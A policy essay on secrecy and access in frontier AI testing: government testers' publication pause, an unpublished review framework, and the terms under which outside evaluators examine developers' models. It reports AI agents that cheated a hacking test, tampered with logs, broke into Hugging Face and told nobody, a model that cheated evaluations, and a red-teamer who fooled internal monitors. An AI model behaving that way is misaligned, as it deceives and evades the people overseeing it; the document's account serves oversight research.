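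The NSA also sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody with the right expertise to catch the agency's errors. The NSA has interests besides testing. Three days after the order, a presidential memorandum told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. An agency that wants to use a model's hacking ability may be reluctant to tell the public how strong that ability is.

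The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies gaps that would exist even if the NSA tested perfectly. Major developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, or 30 days could be too short to find the risks. The order also provides no new funding. But developers may face more pressure to take part than the word "voluntary" suggests. A company that saw the government force Anthropic's models offline in June might well hesitate to refuse.

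### The order to stop publishing

In the week after the president signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while agencies carried out the order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results within government. Gizmodo, relaying the Journal's unnamed sources, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible for the pause. His office later asked companies to hold models back from UK AISI. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

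Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) gives the full text. Budd accepted that the NSA should assess hacking risks and asked only that CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings help outside researchers and the companies that build benchmarks. He noted that CAISI had used its reports to warn businesses about security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

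His argument was about American competitiveness and hardly touched on the public's right to know. That may have made it more persuasive to the people he was writing to, but they could also easily satisfy him by publishing only the reports on Chinese models.

NIST's page for CAISI lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, about a week after the pause. CAISI must have published at least one assessment since then. Yet ABC News wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. The evidence fits a partial exception for foreign models better than a general return to publishing, though one assessment is not enough to establish a policy.

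If a state tester is allowed to publish only faults in its rivals' models, its reports could all be accurate and still mislead readers about which models are safe. The number of reports it publishes would therefore overstate its usefulness.

### The framework that the government will not release

The order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. They finished it on time, and White House staff briefed companies on it on 4 August. Axios reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would learn the details. Axios's sources expected the framework to set the rules for confidentiality, protection against insiders and nondisclosure. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released it by 10 September.

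Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against abuses of executive power, requested the document on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's objection that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers can have them, with no oversight from Congress or outside experts. Allen also says the process has no legal authority. The order disclaims any power to license models, so the framework formally gives the government no veto, but nobody outside the process can check how it works in practice.

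The government agreed in September to produce key documents but then declined, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal.

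The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another seven-page record is a draft executive order from May, which the government cites as the record of its legal authority. The other 28 records are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The earliest message dates from 25 June, so the government was approving partners about five weeks before it finished the rules.

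The government refused, saying disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a cybersecurity law, commercial confidentiality and the privacy of presidential and legal advice, and said it could not separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims.

### How much of a report needs to be secret

One argument for secrecy is that attackers could use what testers publish. According to the Journal, the order to CAISI came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. If a tester reports that a model found a security flaw in software that hospitals use, anyone who reads the report before the hospitals install a fix knows where to look. Attackers could also use a published jailbreak until the developer blocks it.

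Published test results can also reveal what a government knows. If the questions draw on intelligence about a foreign hacking group, the group could learn from them how closely someone is watching it. A biology report that identifies the steps testers found most worrying also shows a would-be poisoner which steps matter. Developers could also train a model to score just below a published threshold.

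These dangers are real, but they affect some parts of a report much more than others.

| Part of a report | Who could misuse it | How long it needs protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unfixed software flaws and working jailbreaks | Criminals and hostile states | Until there is a fix and users have had time to install it |
| Classified questions and marking schemes | Hostile states, and developers who want a better score | Possibly for many years |
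| Overall scores and comparisons with older models | Rivals who want to know which model to steal | Little reason for secrecy once the model is on sale |
| What kind of access the testers had, and for how long | Almost nobody | None |
| Whether the developer fixed the problems | Attackers, if the report describes a problem that remains | Until the fix, with no need to hide that a problem exists |

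The strongest evidence that governments can publish more comes from Britain, where UK AISI regularly reports how models do on its hacking tests without giving readers a working attack. CAISI's reports on Chinese models also discuss security weaknesses. Attackers may learn less from a government report on DeepSeek, because its weights are public and they can test the model themselves. But UK AISI and Anthropic have also publicly described the abilities of Mythos Preview, whose weights are not public.

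When the state stays silent, people also have to rely mainly on the developer's account. If a government tester disagrees with that account but cannot say so, secrecy mainly protects the company from being contradicted.

A harder objection is that facts that are harmless on their own can become harmful in combination. A hostile state could estimate the classified threshold by collecting many scores. That risk justifies rounding the scores or publishing a range, but not hiding who did the test, how much time they had or whether the model was released to customers with known problems.

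The case for secrecy applies even less to the framework, because it contains procedures rather than test results. Some of its seven pages may describe the threshold, and an attacker could use the names of trusted partners to choose targets. But the government could publish how a company applies, how long a review lasts and how to appeal without naming anyone. The Federation of American Scientists similarly suggests that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does.

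### Possible remedies

The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would raise CAISI's funding, would also write the institute's role into law. Transformer argues that this would make CAISI harder to abolish and help it attract staff. The bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have discussed moving it to other departments, including Energy, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety.

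A legal basis would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. The White House removed one director and stopped the reports, but left CAISI in existence. To protect against this, a law would need to give CAISI's director a fixed term and require CAISI to publish, with named exceptions. Moving CAISI to a national security department might bring better facilities, but would probably make publication harder.

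Legal power to demand access would solve a different problem. Bills before Congress would require tests of some models before release, and the Congressional Research Service presents compulsory testing as one of its options. The administration moved a little in this direction on 9 October, when its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents.

Compulsion has drawbacks, though. UK AISI's deep access depends partly on developers' trust, and a company under orders might hand over only what the law requires and communicate through its lawyers. Government access also puts sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems, which the Congressional Research Service warns could attract attackers.

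Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it could not easily force an American company to share a model sold only in the United States, especially if the US government objected. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should depend less on early access, help build a British industry of private assurance firms, and lead research on ways to verify what AI systems do. That would make the institute more useful when a company refuses it access, but the private firms would still need access to the models.

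The Federation of American Scientists proposes bringing in research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which work for the US government under long-term contracts and already have secure buildings and cleared staff. They would assess the NSA's standards, while cleared agencies kept the final decision. These centres don't take money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model passes. But the Defense Department pays them and would choose which of them did the work, so they could contradict it in public less easily than they could catch a technical error.

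Cleared briefings would let some legislators see classified results without making them public. Members of the congressional intelligence committees already receive such briefings on other subjects. In June, such a committee could have asked what CAISI found in Mythos 5 and whether anyone read the findings before imposing the export controls. Those questions would have put some pressure on the officials involved. But legislators have few technical staff, and they can't repeat a test or tell voters what they heard. If the administration also chooses what to show them, they may never learn of a disagreement between the testers and the NSA.

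In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) wants powerful systems to be checked consistently against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. Taylor helped set up CAISI and now runs the company Axiomatic AI. Public benchmarks would let anyone check a score, but developers could also train their models on the questions. A tester could reduce this problem by publishing its methods and sample questions while keeping the rest private.

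Publishing a summary first and the full report later would address much of the remaining problem. A short summary on the day of release could state who tested the model, what access they had, which dangers they examined and whether serious problems remained. The full report could follow once the developer had fixed the flaws. Computer-security researchers already work this way, often giving a company about 90 days before they publish.

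For either to work, the tester has to write the summary, and the delay has to end on a fixed date. CAISI's pause was supposed to last while agencies implemented the executive order, a process with no obvious end. If the law set a deadline, officials who wanted a longer delay would have to ask for it and give a reason each time.

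## What vetted private evaluators are allowed to see and say

The White House could silence CAISI because CAISI is part of the government. A private evaluator doesn't need an official's permission to publish, but it gets access through a contract with the company it examines, and that contract limits what it can say.

### How an organisation becomes vetted

Developers choose their own vetted evaluators, and no law or licence confers that status. The developer agrees with the evaluator what to examine, approves the people who will do the work and has them sign a confidentiality agreement. The non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has published more about these arrangements than most evaluators. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR described its early tests for OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and said that evaluators needed formal arrangements with commitments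 about access.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that the leading developers host outside evaluators in their offices. His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed the idea, according to IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026). Anthropic gave six METR staff laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment team. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

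Anthropic wants expert evaluators who are independent, meaning they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirement, but the operational one is harder for it to meet because its team uses Anthropic's machines in Anthropic's offices.

Developers also vet individuals. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The published terms do not mention nationality, but a stricter lockdown probably would, as the June export controls did. US security clearances normally go only to citizens. Under such rules, an evaluator with an international staff would have to split its team, and the people who understood the evidence best might not be allowed to see it.

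Politics can also decide who counts as trustworthy. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that some evaluators had come under attack for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement focused on how to do the most good, whose members have long worried about AI. If the government approved evaluators, as it already approves trusted partners, an administration could exclude critics because of such ties.

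Each approved organisation also gives attackers one more place to steal secrets from. According to its *Updates* page, METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to some public models and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a government that wanted a lockdown could cite such incidents to justify approving very few evaluators.

### Money and dependence

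METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments and refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. IT之家 lists METR's funders as individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI. In the six months to August 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments, so it could keep operating if it lost any one developer's goodwill.

METR cannot continue its work on the strongest American models if their developers refuse to cooperate. It lists 15 model evaluations since 2023, and 12 of them were partnerships with the developer. The three done without any company involvement all covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download.

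UK AISI's grants create another link, because they fund METR while it reviews the institute's investigation of its own July incident. The review can still have value, but in a lockdown there might be no third organisation with access to judge whether the two were too gentle with each other.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority METR has.

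In May 2026, METR (2026) publicly concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. It criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions, among other faults. A captured reviewer would have been unlikely to publish these criticisms, so they are some evidence of METR's independence.

Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, and their regulator can impose penalties, while METR can only publish its findings or leave.

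### The Frontier Risk Report

METR's broadest assessment, published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought, and told METR how its staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public version.

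It concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

Deep access made the second half of that sentence possible. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that earlier projects could put a limit on the risk only with caveats. This time METR knew enough about how the models were built to conclude that the strongest ones could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down, so monitors that read the reasoning were likely to work. Readers cannot inspect the models' designs, so they have to trust METR on this. A METR researcher had also spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a hostile AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could also read the researcher's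 notes would have caught the attempt almost at once.

METR got better terms than it was used to. The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft as notice a week before publication, and METR made only small edits for accuracy or to add information the companies offered.

METR acknowledged that any company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, read an alarming private report and dropped out, the public report would have looked the same. There is no sign that this happened, but the four companies in the report are the ones that were willing to stay, so readers cannot treat them as a representative sample of the industry.

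The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that several interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without readers being told, and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions.

METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the main question. It gives its need for good relations with the companies as part of the reason, so a reader can't tell how many of these claims it would have cut anyway, as any careful author would cut a weak claim. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator depends on the relationship more than the company does. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies on capabilities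 or safety. This was probably the greater loss to the public, because a customer or regulator could not find out which of the four had the weakest monitoring.

The better terms did not immediately become standard. About five weeks later, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. They approved the finding that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. An approval clause therefore doesn't block every unfavorable finding, but outsiders can't know what METR would have written without it.

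### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders from AI safety organizations examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. They were unpaid and spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

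The investigators found that about 1,200 agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, when they should have been working in isolation. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 700 of them took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring program worked.

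Establishing that motive required the agents' own messages and reasoning. The same records showed that many agents knew the attack had nothing to do with their assignment and carried on. Only a handful considered telling OpenAI, and none did, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). These findings changed the incident from a security failure at one company into evidence about how large groups of agents behave.

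Readers cannot check the reconstruction against the full records, which took skill to read correctly. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. OpenAI also set the scope. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident itself as the last week of that period. METR said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. That is reassuring about the material the team saw, but six days gave them little time to notice whether anything was missing.

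OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outsiders' work informed its analysis, so it is not a fully separate check, and some agreement between the two was to be expected. It also reveals that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so academics with paid accounts could not have studied it before or after the break-in. In a lockdown, many more models would be inaccessible to them.

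### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had far more time for its next large assessment, which estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

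METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes the twofold estimate to most of the METR staff who worked on it, which suggests that some disagreed.

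METR's access mattered because Anthropic's public account was more confident than the one it gave METR. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same risk report that METR read, Brinsa writes, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but accepted that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

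In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers of only the public version could not have known how close the judgment was.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its highest-level judgements about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see where the gaps are.

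Much of the hidden evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Another team might have reached a different estimate from the same material, but no other team has access to it.

The benchmark analysis gives readers a little more information. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Readers can therefore give reasons for preferring 1.4 to 1.9, but they can't assess the interviews in this way.

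When Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October, it said that it could not veto publication and could ask for redactions only in narrow, predefined categories. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) gives customer data, privileged legal material and details of model architecture as examples. Yet for the assessment METR published three weeks later, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Perhaps the work fell under earlier terms because it had begun in August. The next assessment will show whether Anthropic keeps to the narrower categories.

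The subject also explains some of the difference from the Hugging Face case. A competitor can learn much more about how to build a better model from evidence about why a company's research is speeding up than from what agents wrote on a message board. This is the know-how RAND wants governments to protect, so a national security lockdown would probably hide the same evidence even if Anthropic agreed to publish it.

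Earlier reviews had similar gaps. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's first sabotage risk report, METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions the argument depended on, but could not publish the answers.

### The OpenAI dismissals

Evaluators inside a company also learn from its staff, if the staff feel free to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press gave both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

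The researchers dispute that and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone whose job includes briefing an evaluator can still share the wrong document or use the wrong channel. Either way, other employees have learned that a dispute involving contact with an evaluator can end in dismissal, and cautious ones may say less. Anthropic, by contrast, says it encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. A written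 rule stating which employees may share which information with evaluators would protect staff at both companies better than encouragement.

METR kept working with OpenAI, and on 22 October it published the results of a three-week exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

### OpenAI's November terms

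On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. In September Altman had promised outsiders "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

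Transluce gets six weeks of access to a handful of models, at least one of them internal, along with raw chains of thought and selected internal tests. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

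But Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. Under these terms, if Transluce had found warning signs in such a model, it could have told OpenAI and the committee but not Hugging Face or anyone else at risk.

Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models work against their developers' intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the agreement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo may report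 the refusal.

This attestation rule has a reasonable purpose, since one employee can be mistaken about what a large company does. But it also gives the company some control over the evidence it is likely to find most awkward. Five weeks earlier, the company had fired three people in a dispute over information. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits in public an essential part of the agreement.

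Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks like contract work. It may well make models safer, but it shouldn't count as independent review. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

| Work | What the evaluator saw | What the developer controlled |
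|---|---|---|
| METR, Frontier Risk Report (published May 2026) | Strongest internal models at four companies, with raw chains of thought | Use of its non-public information, and the option to leave silently |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | The final model, a "railfree" version and raw chains of thought | Approval of the whole text |
| METR and Redwood Research, Hugging Face break-in (August 2026) | Records of the agents' behaviour, over six days on site | The period defined as the incident, and redactions |
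| METR, research speed at Anthropic (November 2026) | Internal data and about fifteen interviews, over eleven weeks | Redaction of any non-public information |
| Transluce at OpenAI (from December 2026) | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks | Redactions, choice of staff, and a ban on results about internal-only models |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI (announced November 2026) | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Redactions, and confirmation of what employees say |

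Evaluators have been given longer periods of access, but their right to publish has not expanded steadily. METR had its best terms in the spring, when it dealt with four companies at once and wrote about them as a group. A company may be more willing to give up control over a report about the industry than over one about itself alone.

### Making evaluators less dependent

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much to trust an audit. Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes frontier AI auditing. At the first level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess one system. Brundage and colleagues call this the peak of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI. At the second level, which they recommend for the leading developers, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's claims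 and assess the company as a whole.

At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out any material deception by the company. Neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. METR's work at Anthropic has features of the second level, since it drew on interviews and company-wide data. But METR analysed data that Anthropic supplied, so it could not have ruled out a determined deception.

Accreditation means little if evaluators award it to themselves, so Brundage and colleagues want an independently overseen programme with tiers and specialisms. An "auditor of auditors" would run the oversight, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of American listed companies. This body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over the body's standards. They also propose standard contract terms, so that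 developers cannot shop around for the most lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* indicates that OpenAI's pilot already has some rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further and proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to companies and pay them. The money would come from a common pool of fees paid by developers that opted in. Because developers would no longer choose their auditors, auditors would no longer have to please a client to get the next job.

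Pooled funding would do little for METR, which already refuses developers' money. It would help organisations that can't raise $71 million from donors more, as well as commercial auditors, who would otherwise need the developers as customers. Without it, the field may consist of a few charities whose wealthy supporters would have a lot of influence over which dangers are examined.

Neutral assignment would address a more serious problem by preventing developers from rewarding lenient evaluators with repeat invitations. It would need enough competent evaluators, and OpenAI and Anthropic have together named only a handful. The clearinghouse would also be voluntary, so a company that disliked its assigned auditor could withdraw, as companies could from METR's pilot. Rules that made withdrawals public could discourage this, and a law could prevent it by making participation compulsory.

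Accreditation would also move some power from developers to whoever ran the scheme. The Federation of American Scientists wants private auditors partly because it expects recent Supreme Court decisions to make federal agencies less independent of the president. But a president could also put pressure on a federal clearinghouse, which might then steer difficult audits towards friendly firms or refuse accreditation to evaluators the administration distrusted. Giving the clearinghouse's head a fixed term would help, as it would at CAISI. It would also help to publish the reasons for each refusal and to assign audits at random among the evaluators in each specialism.

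### What evaluators would have to disclose

Even a well-funded evaluator with a neutral assignment could have extensive access and still prove little. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this objection in its title. When METR employees were given access to Anthropic's internal AI tools, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, made the related point that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

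Working inside a developer's office does not guarantee a sound evaluation. An evaluator may look in the wrong place, run too few tests or believe a persuasive engineer. Accreditation could deal with much of this by requiring evaluators to disclose how they reached their conclusions from what they saw. Brundage and colleagues want every report to follow a standard structure that covers its scope, level of assurance, reasoning and conclusions, and they would make the disclosure of financial ties compulsory. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

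| A reader's question | What the rules should make public | Practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Did the evaluator see enough? | Everything it asked for and everything the developer refused | Transluce has promised this |
| Did any company drop out? | The name of every company that started | METR's pilot allowed silent exits |
| Would the result hold up? | Methods, number of runs and failed tests, with a repeatable version where safe | Varies, and interviews are hard to repeat |
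| What is missing? | The type of each redaction and the conclusions that depend on it | METR did this for its Anthropic assessment, less fully for its pilot |
| Who has a stake? | Payments, free computing, grants, shares, former jobs and close personal ties | METR discloses many of these |
| Is the finding still current? | The model version, the dates and the changes that would make the finding out of date | Evaluators usually give the dates, but rarely an expiry |

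None of these disclosures would require a company to reveal a model's design. If a developer objected that a list of refused requests would hint at its secrets, the evaluator could describe the requests in general terms. Naming the companies that drop out might also deter some from joining. METR may have been right to let companies drop out unnamed in a first trial, since the alternative could have been no trial at all. That justification gets weaker with each new trial, and METR wants clearer disclosure standards for future assessments.

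Even with disclosure, readers could not recalculate METR's estimate of Anthropic's research speed, because they would still lack most of the evidence. Someone else with access would have to do it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full reports to company boards and, in some cases, to regulators. Boards answer for the company's success as well as its safety, so a regulator would be more independent, if it had staff who could follow the analysis. A second evaluator would test the estimate more directly if someone other than Anthropic assigned it and it worked from the same files without seeing METR's answer. The two evaluators might well disagree, given how ambiguous METR found the evidence, and the public would learn something from the size of the disagreement even if every file stayed secret.

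## How outsiders can work on a model without receiving a copy

The simplest way for a developer to let a second evaluator check the first one's conclusions would be to send both of them the weights. Meta did something similar in February 2023, when it sent its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers. The full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the leak to human and technical errors made worse by weak protection.

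Structured access lets outsiders use a model while the developer keeps the weights. Shevlane (2022) points out in *Structured Access* that weights are information, which anyone can copy, but also a tool that does useful work when a computer runs them. A developer can let others use the tool without giving them the information, and can withdraw access later if a capability turns out to be dangerous, which is impossible once the file has reached BitTorrent.

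Holding back part of the information works less well. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive answers, so they released the model without the code that made it produce text. Shevlane notes that people either couldn't use the model at all or found substitute code online and gained full use of it.

Anyone who pays for a chatbot already has basic structured access, but research often requires more. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, list five things researchers do: sample answers from a model, fine-tune it, inspect its internals, modify them, and use background information such as its training data. Developers can allow different combinations of these through an interface, remote fine-tuning, code that researchers submit, or work on site.

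### An interface with extra signals

A developer can give researchers an extended version of the interface that its paying customers already use. The researcher sends prompts, often thousands using a script, and receives answers and grey-box signals such as next-word probabilities. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request, but the probabilities show a 30% chance that it would have started its answer with "Sure". A tester who saw only the refusal would overestimate the safeguard.

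Bucknall and Trager reviewed published research and interviewed researchers, and found that sampling answers was enough for many evaluations at the time, but the researchers doubted it would be enough for later models. By May 2026, participants at an event described in RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance* thought sampling was no longer enough, partly because models can now recognise a test and change their behaviour. They suggested that evaluators might need to see a model's raw chains of thought and internal representations.

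This kind of interface rules out most interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal computations produce its answers. This research often requires altering an activation to see whether the answer changes. Extra signals also help people steal a model. Hurel and colleagues list such theft among the risks of letting people query a model, and they cite researchers who stole part of a commercial language model.

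Bucknall and Trager proposed a "research API", an interface built for outside research. It would show probabilities, allow fine-tuning, keep old versions available and include information on how the developer trained the model. It would also offer families of models that differ in one respect. A researcher could then compare a model before and after one stage of training to find out whether that stage introduced a fault.

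Most academics are offered much less. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, examined ten programmes that gave researchers access to AI in September 2026. Six granted credits to spend on models or computing, two offered subscription seats, one allocated computing time and one offered a mixture. These programmes mostly make ordinary access cheaper rather than giving researchers deeper access to the models.

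An award may not lead even to ordinary access, because the recipient's institution, as well as the developer, can block it. Lavinda's team at a US university won a 25-seat workspace, but the university required staff to seek approval even for free AI tools. Eighteen days after Lavinda asked, the only response was an automatic ticket. This single case doesn't show how common such delays are.

### Remote fine-tuning

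With remote fine-tuning, the researcher sends training examples to the developer, who uses them to train a separate copy of the model on the developer's own machines. The researcher can then query the fine-tuned copy but never receives its weights. Some projects need more control, since a researcher might want to write the formula that scores the model's answers during training or use reinforcement learning.

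Fine-tuning access lets outsiders test what a model could do after further training. A tester can check whether training on a few hundred examples removes the model's safeguards or brings out an ability it had seemed to lack. A researcher could also train a copy to conceal something and then see whether a lie-detection method catches it. Fine-tuning alone does not reveal what changed inside the model, so it can show that a safeguard is fragile but not why.

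Developers have good reason to be cautious, because a copy without safeguards is more dangerous than the original. Shevlane suggests that developers vet each proposed change. In a discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, one commenter accepted that fine-tuning could leak trade secrets and enable misuse, but expected companies to build safer tools for it anyway, because they will want to rely less on trusting their own employees as models become more valuable. The commenter argued that once companies have tools that are safe in the hands of a dishonest employee, they can offer them to outsiders at little extra cost. The commenter estimated that the risk need not rise much if there were about one outsider for every five employees with access.

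### Submitted code

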